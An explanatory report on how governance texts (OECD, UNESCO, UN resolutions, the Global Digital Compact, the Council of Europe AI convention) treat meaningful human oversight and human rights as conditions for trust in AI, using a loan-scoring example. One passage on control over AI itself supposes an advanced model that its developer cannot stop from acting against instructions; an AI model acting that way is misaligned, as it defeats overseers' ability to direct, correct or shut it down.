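# Meaningful human oversight and human rights protection as conditions for public trust in AI: what governance texts require

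## What the phrase claims and where its terms come from

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means supervision by people who can notice problems and act on them. Governments, regulators and companies have promised it in declarations, treaties and laws, often on the grounds that the public will trust AI only if people meaningfully oversee it and states and companies protect human rights. The wording varies. The International Development Law Organization (IDLO), an intergovernmental body that works on the rule of law, lists meaningful human oversight among "the foundations of trustworthy and sustainable innovation". In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, the leaders of nine countries and nine companies tied "the necessary trust among all stakeholders" to strict safety standards, oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation.

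Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applications. A woman applies for a loan to replace her car, and the system gives her a low score and recommends a refusal. A clerk opens the file, reads the recommendation and clicks "confirm". The clerk is the overseer, the person whose job is to supervise the system or check its outputs. The applicant is the affected person, the person the bank makes a decision about with the help of AI. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, the software company that built the scoring system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the bank, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer.

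The click doesn't show whether the clerk oversaw anything. That depends on how long the clerk had, whether the clerk could see why the score was low, and what happened to the last colleague who overruled the system. A clerk who approves outputs without really examining them is rubber-stamping. Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has the knowledge, time, authority and means to change the outcome. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), similarly distinguishes involvement that improves a system's decisions from a procedural formality. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough.

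The applicant also needs things that a conscientious clerk does not give her. In *Human rights in the loop*, a commentary on the committee's report, Crick (2026) points out that her ability to act may depend on knowing that AI played a part, understanding enough to challenge it, and having somewhere effective to take the challenge.

### Three parts joined by "conditions"

The phrase combines oversight, rights protection and public trust. People and institutions can carry out the first two, but no legislature can order trust, because it is a state of mind in other people.

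Oversight and rights protection overlap. The Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of data protection authorities, treats the danger to people's rights as greatest when a decision lacks meaningful oversight or when the affected person has no effective way to contest it (*Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems*, 2025). Oversight therefore helps protect rights, but it does not guarantee them. A diligent clerk can apply a lending rule that discriminates, and the bank may have broken privacy law before the clerk opened the file. The Assembly warned that oversight will not repair "a poorly designed or developed, mis-applied or otherwise fundamentally flawed AI system".

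The word "conditions" is ambiguous. It could mean necessary conditions, without which the result cannot occur, or sufficient conditions, which guarantee it. The result is also ambiguous. It could be that a system is trusted, meaning that people have confidence in it, or that it is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves their confidence, and many things are one without the other.

Each combination depends on different evidence. If oversight and rights protection are necessary for being trusted, people should withhold trust from systems that lack them, which surveys and experiments can test. If they are sufficient for being trusted, people should come to trust any well-overseen, rights-respecting system, even if they have heard nothing good about it. Whether they are necessary for deserving trust is a question about risk, namely whether an unsupervised system could still be reliable and fair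 enough to merit confidence. Whether they are sufficient for deserving trust depends on how much "rights protection" includes, since a scoring system that respects everyone's rights and has an attentive overseer may still be bad at predicting who will repay a loan.

Official texts use both readings. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, wrote that AI can count as trustworthy "only if" its development and use respect widely shared ethical values, which makes respect for those values a necessary condition for deserving trust. A few pages earlier, the Commission made the much weaker claim that guaranteeing respect for fundamental values and rights "facilitates acceptance by the public", meaning that it helps AI to be trusted. The Global Privacy Assembly likewise lists benefits of oversight that serve "to foster trust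 amongst data subjects". Neither body promises that oversight and rights protection will be enough. On the reading that best fits their words, the two are necessary for trustworthiness and helpful for trust, and it is an empirical assumption that trustworthiness leads to trust.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The Commission's 2019 paper also defines three ways to arrange oversight. With a human in the loop, a person intervenes in every decision cycle, so the refusal letter stays in the system until the clerk confirms it. With a human on the loop, the system sends out refusals by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. The Commission also counts intervention during the system's design as human on the loop. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it. At the bank, senior management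 would have this role and could also decide not to use the system at all. The Commission added that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

The first two arrangements can be told apart by what happens when the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the human in the loop as a gate and the human on the loop as a switch. They place the division between levels 5 and 6 of a well-known scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the clerk who reviews refusals is away, no refusal goes through at level 5, but every refusal goes through at level 6 once the time to veto runs out.

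Baum and Laux argue that an overseer, strictly speaking, is always on the loop. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations and intervene in order to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. A clerk who must click for a process to continue is part of that process. The clerk may also oversee it, but the two roles conflict, because running a process makes the clerk familiar with it, while overseeing it requires some critical distance. Their definition is stricter than the Commission's usage, in which a human in the loop is one way of achieving oversight. Under either definition, a mandatory click is not evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

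Then there is the question of what the overseer watches. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, separate three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with the deployed system over many cases, and can end in retraining or redesign.
- Compliance oversight enforces the law and contracts on those who run the system, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining after reports from patients.

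People at different layers of oversight notice different problems. Suppose the bank's system starts refusing applicants from one district twice as often as before. The clerk, who sees one file at a time, will probably never notice. An analyst with three months of data will notice, but too late for the people already refused. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. The Global Privacy Assembly accepts that checking every decision is sometimes impracticable because of scale and speed, and suggests that organisations check samples in those cases. It also distinguishes oversight from human review, which comes after a decision and lets the affected person present their case.

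The Paris Declaration's passage on trust refers to national authorities overseeing the companies that develop advanced models. It does not cover a clerk's oversight of individual decisions, so a government could honour the commitment in full without changing anything for the loan applicant.

### Who owes what to whom

Binding law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce. A treaty binds the states that join it, while a statute, or an EU regulation such as the AI Act, binds companies and public bodies directly. Much of the language about trust is in soft law, meaning declarations, recommendations and principles that no court or regulator can enforce as such. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. Yuval Shany, in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution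 devoted only to the human rights impacts of AI. The resolution's preamble includes "meaningful human oversight" beside "access to effective remedies".

Soft law can still have effects. The members of the Global Privacy Assembly are the authorities that enforce data protection statutes at home, so their resolution, which binds nobody, gives a fair hint of how they may read the laws that do bind. (The US Federal Trade Commission abstained from it.)

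With human rights protection, too, it matters who owes the duty. Human rights treaties bind states, and lawyers usually divide a state's duties into three kinds. To respect rights, the state must not violate them itself, for instance by running a discriminatory scoring system in a welfare office. To protect rights, it must stop others from violating them, which includes regulating private banks. To fulfil rights, it must take positive steps, such as funding the courts or complaints bodies that make rights usable.

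The bank has signed no treaty, but the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights apply to it at the international level. The Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, and Shany notes that the new resolution cites them among its foundations. Under the Principles, a company's responsibility to respect human rights means that it should avoid infringing them, carry out due diligence to find and deal with harms connected to its business, and help to put right the harms it causes. The Principles use the word "duty" for states and "responsibility" for companies because international human rights law does not generally bind companies directly. The Principles are soft law, so a bank that ignores them breaks no treaty. Its enforceable obligations come from the statutes that a state passes to meet its own duty to protect. When states and companies sign the same declaration promising to protect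 rights, the promise therefore commits them to different things.

### Where the terms come from

Legal limits on automated decisions are much older than talk of a "human in the loop". France's data protection law of 1978 barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred administrative and private decisions of that kind from being based on such a profile alone. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 created a Europe-wide right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal traits. Creditworthiness was one of its examples, so EU law has addressed cases like that of the woman with the car loan for three decades. The right is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). All these rules restrict decisions made without a person, but they don't specify how much a person has to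 do to count as involved.

The use of "meaningful" to describe human oversight comes from the debate on weapons. In 2013 Article 36, a British campaign group, began calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. It argued that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should stay in control of decisions about lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. Diplomats and scholars quickly adopted the phrase. "Control" seemed more precise than "loop", and "meaningful" stressed the quality of that control.

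Nobody had worked out what "meaningful human control" meant, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, report a dispute similar to the later one about loan clerks. Some writers held that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures would preserve control. Others insisted that a human operator must decide on each individual attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the dispute hard to settle without a theory of control. They argued that a person's presence is not enough, because someone in the loop can have too little information or too few options, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", as an earlier paper had put it. They also argued that the power to affect the outcome is not enough if the person lacks the capacity to respond properly or doesn't understand what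 the system can do.

They built their own account on a philosophical theory of moral responsibility and set two necessary conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tracing requires that someone can always follow an outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. Suppose the loan applicant's income dipped because she was on parental leave, and the bank's own policy is to disregard such dips. If the system lowers her score anyway, it fails tracking. If nobody at the bank or the software company understood the model well enough to answer for what it did, the arrangement fails tracing in any meaningful sense, even with the clerk's name on the file. Blaming the clerk would be unfair, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may struggle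 to assign responsibility to people who never had the relevant kind of control.

Neither condition mentions approving individual outputs. A system could meet both without anyone checking each case, and it could fail both even if someone had to click to approve every output. That helps to explain why the idea spread so widely; Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, observes that people now use the term in many contexts besides weapons. But the aim changed as the idea spread. Meaningful human control is meant to avoid responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a machine does. Oversight, as Baum and Laux define it, aims to reduce risk, and they deliberately leave theories of moral responsibility out of the definition. A bank could achieve either aim without the other, since someone could be clearly responsible for a dangerous system,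 or nobody for a safe one.

The word "oversight" gained its standing in European policy largely through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed to draft ethics guidelines. The group published a draft in December 2018, received comments from 511 organisations, individuals and others, and delivered its revision in March 2019. "Human agency and oversight" came first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group derived this requirement from respect for human autonomy. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight* reproduces the passage, in which the group wrote that AI should support people's own decisions, foster fundamental rights and allow for human oversight. When the Commission endorsed the requirements, it added that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs.

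The guidelines were non-binding, and the Commission stated that they created no new legal obligations. Five years later, EU legislators wrote in recital 7 of the AI Act that the common rules for high-risk AI systems should take the guidelines into account (quoted in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*). A recital explains a law but imposes no duty of its own. Article 14 contains the binding requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

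## What international declarations commit governments to

The EU could turn its ethics guidelines into law because it has a legislature. There is no global equivalent, so governments that want common rules on AI have mostly written recommendations, resolutions and compacts, all of which are soft law. The similar wording of these texts can hide differences in whom they address, which verbs they use, what actions they call for, how compliance is judged, and what the consequences of failure are.

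### Reading the main texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The Principles address the governments that adhere to them and "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life cycle. In the earlier car loan example, both the software company and the bank would be AI actors. The Principles say that AI actors "should" respect human rights and give people harmed by a system enough information to challenge its output. AI actors should also put safeguards in place, and the Principles give human agency and oversight as an example (in 2019 the example was "human determination"). Because oversight is only an example and not a requirement, the bank could test its system for discrimination once a year, call that its safeguard, and leave the clerk with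 no power to overrule a score.

The safeguards are supposed to suit the context and match the state of the art. Experts could disagree about whether the bank's safeguards do this, but nobody has the authority to decide. OECD committees monitor what governments do and publish reports, so a government that does little risks being criticized in them.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced a longer text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted it by acclamation in November 2021, according to *A Role for the Human Rights Council*, a paper on the website of Luxembourg's mission in Geneva. The Recommendation again mostly uses "should", but some of its provisions are more definite. It says states should make sure that someone can always trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity.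 It also says a human should have the final say where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, and that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. An outsider could check a government's conduct against some of these provisions. The loan applicant gains little from them, since she can try another bank next month and the first bank's refusal probably isn't "hard to reverse".

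UNESCO's members agreed to apply the Recommendation voluntarily. However, the organisation's constitution, which is a treaty, obliges them to submit such texts to their competent authorities and to report on what they have done. Their only binding duties are therefore procedural, and a government may report that it took no action.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI, 78/265, in March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and the Assembly adopted the text without a vote, with more than 120 other states as co-sponsors (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, UN News). Nover (2024), writing for GZERO, described the resolution's boldest sentence as a pledge to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI where it is "impossible" to run a system without breaking international human rights law, or where a system creates "undue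 risks" for people's rights.

The Assembly addressed this call to states and, where applicable, to others. It covers AI that nobody could run without violating human rights law, and AI whose risks to people's rights are "undue". The call does not bind states, and few systems would meet the first criterion. For example, if a bank's software marks down people who took parental leave, the software company could retrain it, so it is not impossible to operate lawfully. The call would then cover the software only if it posed "undue risks", which the Assembly did not define.

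The Assembly used a weaker verb for human oversight. It "encourages" states to promote such oversight, where appropriate and in line with their national priorities, and lists review of automated decisions as one way to do so. The list also includes human alternatives and effective redress, but the items are joined by "or", so a state could offer the applicant either review or redress, but not both, and still say it had done what the Assembly encouraged.

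Critics also objected to the resolution's scope, which excludes military AI, the field in which the term "meaningful human control" originated. The South Centre (2024), a think tank whose members are developing countries, thought the text framed AI too positively and did not sufficiently recognise its risks.

In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the UN's Pact for the Future. Its wording, "we commit", is the strongest of the four. Governments commit to appropriate safeguards against harm to human rights from digital technologies, including due diligence and effective mechanisms for oversight and remedy. They also endorse "effective human oversight" across the life cycle of these technologies. The Compact's first draft mentioned human rights 27 times in 13 pages, according to the Luxembourg paper.

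It is easy to mention a principle in a declaration, but the commitments that governments have demonstrably kept are about creating institutions. They promised an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and both now exist. It was clear what keeping those promises involved, because the text named each institution and the UN could create it. It is harder to tell whether governments have kept a promise of "appropriate safeguards".

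The table sets out the answers for these four texts and for Human Rights Council Resolution 63/15 of October 2026.

| Text | Who | Verb | To do what | Test | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Adhering governments; AI actors, including companies | "should" | Respect human rights; adopt safeguards, such as human oversight | Fits the context and the state of the art | OECD monitoring and reports |
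| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Member states, with guidance for other AI actors | "should" | Keep people responsible; leave grave decisions to humans; avoid social scoring and mass surveillance | Partly checkable by outsiders | States must report, but may report inaction |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) | Member states and, where applicable, others | "calls upon"; for oversight, "encourages" | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law; promote oversight | "Impossible" to comply, or "undue" risk | No sanction |
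| Global Digital Compact (2024) | UN member states | "commit" | Set up safeguards, due diligence, oversight and remedies | "Appropriate" and "effective" | Review by the Assembly in 2027 |
| Human Rights Council Resolution 63/15 (2026) | Mainly states | "calls upon" | Consider human rights when regulating AI; address negative effects | "Appropriate" measures | No sanction |

### The Human Rights Council's resolution of October 2026

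Bangladesh led the work on Resolution 63/15 and, according to a Bengali-language report by bdnews24.com (2026), presented the draft with Algeria, Austria, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. The UN Human Rights Council had touched on the subject since 2019 in resolutions on digital technology in general, such as *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023). According to ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society*, the Council stressed in one earlier resolution that some uses of AI present "an unacceptable risk to human rights" but did not call for a ban on them. An unacceptable risk would seem to justify a ban, or at least a moratorium.

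In his commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI, the lawyer Yuval Shany divides Resolution 63/15 into a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. In UN resolutions, the preamble gives background and reasons, while the operative paragraphs contain the requests and decisions. The phrase "meaningful human oversight" appears in the preamble, in a list of things to promote that also includes transparency, explainability, accountability, accessibility, appropriate safeguards and access to effective remedies. The list doesn't specify how much time or authority a bank clerk, for example, needs for such oversight.

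Oversight and remedies are both in that list, but they have different legal backing. The Council begins by citing the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined. Article 2 already obliges those states to provide an effective remedy to anyone whose Covenant rights are violated, so on remedies the Council was applying an existing duty to a new technology. No article of the Covenant mentions human oversight of machines. A lawyer might argue that the right to privacy or to a fair hearing requires some human involvement in a decision, and could cite the preamble in support, but the argument would have to rest mainly on the treaty.

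The operative part opens by stating that AI can both help and harm human rights, and that international law applies to its design, development, deployment, use and governance. States therefore cannot argue that the treaties are too old to cover AI. The Council then calls on states to consider human rights when they draw up their own AI rules, and to take appropriate measures against negative effects. Those rules should allow for different national contexts and capacities, encourage other states to take part in AI regulation, and provide access to information about AI systems.

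Access to information is the most useful of these to the loan applicant, because she can't contest a score she doesn't know about. The other commitments leave governments a lot of room. The duty to "consider" human rights is a duty of process, so a government would meet it even if it thought about the applicant and decided that one click was enough protection. Each government also judges for itself, at least in the first instance, which measures are appropriate.

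The preamble recommends that states and businesses carry out human rights due diligence and impact assessments. The UN human rights office went into more detail in a report to the Council's previous session. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wants states to carry out due diligence systematically, especially for high-risk public and military uses. It says states' duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights cover the procurement and sale of AI as well as its operation, so a welfare office would have to examine a scoring system before signing the contract. The office's recommendations would be easier to audit than the preamble's, and they cover military uses, which the General Assembly left out in 2024.

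Shany calls the resolution "a welcome development" and takes it as a sign that states are increasingly interested in specifying human rights standards for AI, but he also finds that it "falls short in several ways". A year earlier, Shany (2025) had argued for something more ambitious, an international AI bill of human rights, in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*.

In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society organisations praised the text's attention to economic, social and cultural rights and to the environment, but regretted that it does not adequately address surveillance or freedom of assembly and association. They also wanted stronger language on historically marginalised groups. The gap on surveillance matters for remedies because, unlike a borrower who receives a refusal letter, someone whom a camera system has flagged at a demonstration may never learn that there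 is anything to challenge.

In *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, an article for the International Commission of Jurists, Velez (2026) singles out the resolution's insistence that technical capacity should not be concentrated in a few hands. The preamble supports technology transfer and access to open models so that developing countries can have "full, equal and meaningful participation" in discussions of AI. "Meaningful" thus applies to the participation of countries as well as to the work of an overseer, and the first use may have been more pressing for many of the governments behind the resolution.

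### The argument over rights at the Global Dialogue

On 6 and 7 July 2026, three months before the resolution, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Governments had promised this forum in the Compact. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the event's official page, offers every country a place in the discussions. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended.

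In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns reviewed the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law". The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did Japan, Türkiye or a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity. The scholars conclude that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

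Governments' positions differ, but not neatly between rich and poor countries. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, as do six of the eight states that presented Resolution 63/15, including Bangladesh. China and Japan had seats on the Human Rights Council in October, and neither asked for a vote on the resolution. A bloc's statement contains what well over a hundred governments can agree to say in a few minutes, so an omission is better evidence of priorities than of opposition.

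Ayalew and his co-authors found that universal access to AI technology, together with the capacity to govern it, was the recurring theme most likely to produce commitments. That capacity also affects oversight. A ministry that buys a benefits system from a foreign provider but has no staff who can examine the model is in much the same position as a clerk who sees only a score and a button.

In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September, 128 delegations discussed AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, summed up the demand as AI governance that is "human-centered, inclusive and attentive to the needs of developing countries".

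They objected in November, when a draft on the UN's own role came to the Assembly's committee on economic and development matters. Russia introduced the text, which would affirm the UN's part in bringing countries together on non-military AI in development and which also deals with support for the scientific panel and the Dialogue. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the reasons:

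- The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.
- The EU complained that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process in advance.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting the rules for it.
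- Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a proper part in the next Dialogue.

None of these reasons concerns whether humans should oversee AI. Governments can accept the same sentence about oversight and still disagree about who will develop it, in which forum and at whose expense. They have to settle those questions before the sentence can become a rule.

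### Control over decisions and control over AI itself

The agreement on "human control" is also weaker than it appears, because the phrase has two meanings. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that António Guterres, the departing UN Secretary-General, has repeatedly said that AI must not replace human agency and "must always be under human control". A loan applicant could take this to mean that people will make decisions about people. Someone who works on the safety of advanced AI would more likely take it to mean that humans will remain able to direct, correct and shut down the most capable systems.

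Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" if left unchecked (Raja, 2026, *UN: Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief*). He wanted "cast-iron guarantees" on safety and security "before it is too late". Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) adds that Türk asked the governments that host AI companies, and those in the companies' supply chains, to agree on red lines. He also called for independent verification of AI safety and said he would write to the companies himself.

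The five questions give quite different answers here. Türk was addressing a small number of governments and companies, not every state that might use a scoring system. A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whereas most of the declarations ask for safeguards that suit the context. And independent verification would be a real test, with someone other than the developer applying it. (On consequences his speech was no stronger than the declarations, since a High Commissioner can't compel anyone.)

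A country could have either kind of control without the other. Its banks might use a well-tested model that follows instructions but rejects thousands of applicants without human review. Or every bank might employ careful clerks with full authority to overrule the model's scores, while the model's developer cannot reliably stop it from acting against instructions, a problem the clerks could not fix. The Paris Declaration's promise of national oversight for companies that build advanced models relates to Türk's concern, as does its call for independent evaluation. When a politician says that human control will earn the public's trust, it is fair to ask which kind they mean.

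### Whether soft law is worth having

The main advantage of soft law is how many governments it reaches. Within a few years, states that would never ratify an AI treaty accepted UNESCO's text or let the General Assembly adopt its own without a vote. Soft law also gives lawmakers a common vocabulary. The EU's legislators and the negotiators of the Council of Europe's binding convention on AI both kept their definitions of an "AI system" close to the OECD's, so its influence is easy to trace in the wording. The Commission's ethics guidelines similarly influenced the AI Act.

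Soft law is also useful to people outside government, because campaigners are better placed when they can quote a government's own words back to it. ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, a joint statement by civil society groups on resolution 78/265, urged states to use the resolution together with UN texts that deal more closely with human rights, especially in the negotiations on the Compact. The groups treated the resolution as a minimum to build on.

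But the breadth and the vagueness have the same cause. Governments readily agree to "appropriate" measures because each will decide what is appropriate. When a draft touched on institutions and the balance of influence, 104 of the 183 states that took part in the November vote declined to support it. Declarations can also become a substitute for law. A minister who doesn't want to regulate banks can point to the resolutions the country has supported, and governments have been restating principles in the Council's texts since 2019.

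There is also some reason to doubt that soft law leads to hard law. People remember the principles that ended up in statutes and forget those that didn't. The EU had restricted automated decisions since 1995 and might have legislated on AI without any guidelines. There is good evidence that declarations shape the wording of later laws, but it is much harder to show that a government switched off a system because the General Assembly called on it to do so.

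Governments that don't keep their commitments may also lose public trust. Rahman told the Assembly in September that trust "must be earned through consistency between words and deeds". He was speaking of international institutions, but the point applies to AI. A government that promises meaningful oversight but provides only token human oversight gives people a reason to distrust its next promise.

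None of the five texts gives the woman who wanted the car loan a form to fill in or an office to complain to. They might help her indirectly, if a legislator borrows their wording for a lending law or a judge cites it when interpreting an older one. Until then, her rights against the bank depend on the law of the country where she lives.

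## How the Council of Europe convention turns principles into treaty duties

A treaty can change that law, because states that join one must bring their own rules into line with it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU although every EU country belongs to it. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe (2024) adopted its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened the treaty for signature on 5 September. The treaty is not yet in force, so no government has to comply with it.

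Under many of the convention's provisions, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures to achieve a particular aim. "Shall" creates a duty, unlike the "should" of the OECD and UNESCO texts. "Maintain" lets a government count the laws it already has. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) says that these measures can also include guidance, circulars and other steps without legal force. The drafters wanted states to apply existing human rights when AI is involved and did not intend to create new ones.

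According to its opening lines, the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. But nearly everything the drafters wrote about human oversight is in the report, and the phrase "human oversight" appears nowhere in the treaty.

### What the main articles require

Under the general duty in Article 4, each party must make sure that activities involving AI, from design to retirement, are consistent with its obligations to protect human rights. The drafters expect governments to check that their existing laws still work. For example, if a country's equality law covered decisions by officials but not scores produced by software, its government would need to close that gap.

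Article 8 requires states to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The drafters understood oversight very broadly. Their examples include regulators, audits and impact assessments, but also ethical guidelines and awareness programmes. They "encouraged" states to include human oversight. A government could therefore consider it adequate to require a yearly audit from the bank in the car loan example, without checking whether a clerk reads the files.

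Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards for people affected by an AI system that "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights", in accordance with applicable international and domestic law. The drafters suggested that these safeguards should include human review before or after a decision. Where appropriate, the people assigned to oversight should also have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and the system should respond to its operator and have limits that it cannot override. These suggestions cover control over both the decisions and the AI itself. They describe meaningful oversight well, though they omit the time reviewers need, but they are commentary rather than treaty text, and the drafters offered them only as examples, introduced with "for instance".

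Under the same article, states "shall seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people are told when they are interacting with an AI system. The drafters had chatbots on government websites in mind. The loan applicant deals only with a clerk, so she would probably never receive this notice.

Article 14 of the convention, on remedies, requires parties to ensure that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is documented and given to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to affected people. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". Parties must also give people an effective way to complain to the competent authorities.

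The words "substantially informed" are valuable because they cover decisions in which a person took part. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a bank a reason to have a clerk approve decisions so that it can argue they are not solely automated. Under the treaty, the applicant would still have a claim to information if an automated score had largely determined the decision. However, each state decides what "substantially" and "significantly" mean. The duty to provide remedies also applies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", so Article 14 does not create a remedy where no existing obligation requires one.

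Article 16 requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must continue throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. Testing before first use and consulting the people affected are required only "where appropriate". A government may sort systems into risk classes itself or require the organisations that run them to do the assessments. The Council of Europe offers a non-binding method, HUDERIA, for these assessments.

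Article 16 also requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that finds a use incompatible may still choose some other "appropriate" measure.

Overall, the duties on information and complaints are more definite than those on oversight. A lawyer can check whether a complaints office exists and whether an applicant received enough information to use it, but would find it much harder to prove that oversight was not "adequate".

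Under Article 12, states are also to take measures, "as appropriate", to promote the reliability of AI systems "and trust in their outputs". Taken literally, promoting trust in outputs is an odd aim, because someone who trusts every output is a poor overseer. The drafters listed automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, among the ways AI can lead to discrimination. Their commentary on Article 12 refers to "justified public trust", which is a better formulation because a state should make systems reliable and give people evidence of it, without urging them to believe whatever the system produces.

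### Companies, security and research

The treaty treats public bodies and companies differently. States must apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. If a welfare office hires a software company to score benefit claims, the state's treaty duties still cover that scoring.

For other private activity, including an ordinary bank's lending, a state must "address risks and impacts", but it can choose how. It may apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". The drafters wrote that these measures could be voluntary and need not involve new legislation. Each state must formally declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and may change that choice later.

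The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces three declarations on how parties will deal with companies. Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and the EU says it will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures instead. Once these parties are bound, a Norwegian borrower could expect her government to apply the remedies article to banks, while a Ukrainian borrower might have only an industry code to rely on, provided the code serves the treaty's purpose.

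Some activities fall outside the treaty:

- National defence is excluded completely.
- States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, although other international law still applies.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

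The security exemption does not cover ordinary police work, or a system with both security and civilian uses when someone uses it for a civilian purpose. Suppose a camera system flags someone at a demonstration. The treaty applies if the police are using the system to investigate a crime. It may not apply if the government says national security is at stake, and the person flagged is unlikely to have the evidence to dispute that claim.

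### Who checks compliance

The Framework Convention has no court of its own. The parties' representatives will meet as a Conference of the Parties, which can discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the text. Each state must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public bodies and companies. If two parties disagree about the treaty, they must settle the matter through negotiation or other peaceful means, which could include arbitration or a court if both agree.

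Individuals cannot complain to the Conference, and the treaty sets no timetable for its meetings. In practice, enforcement will depend on Article 26, which requires each state to have at least one domestic body overseeing compliance. The body must act independently and impartially and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. A state can assign this role to an existing regulator, such as its data protection authority. The drafters also allowed for oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies", so a ministry's own unit might qualify if it is independent enough of the people it supervises.

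### Signatures and ratifications

A state that signs the treaty signals that it intends to join, but it becomes bound only after it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force. The treaty enters into force a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, have ratified it.

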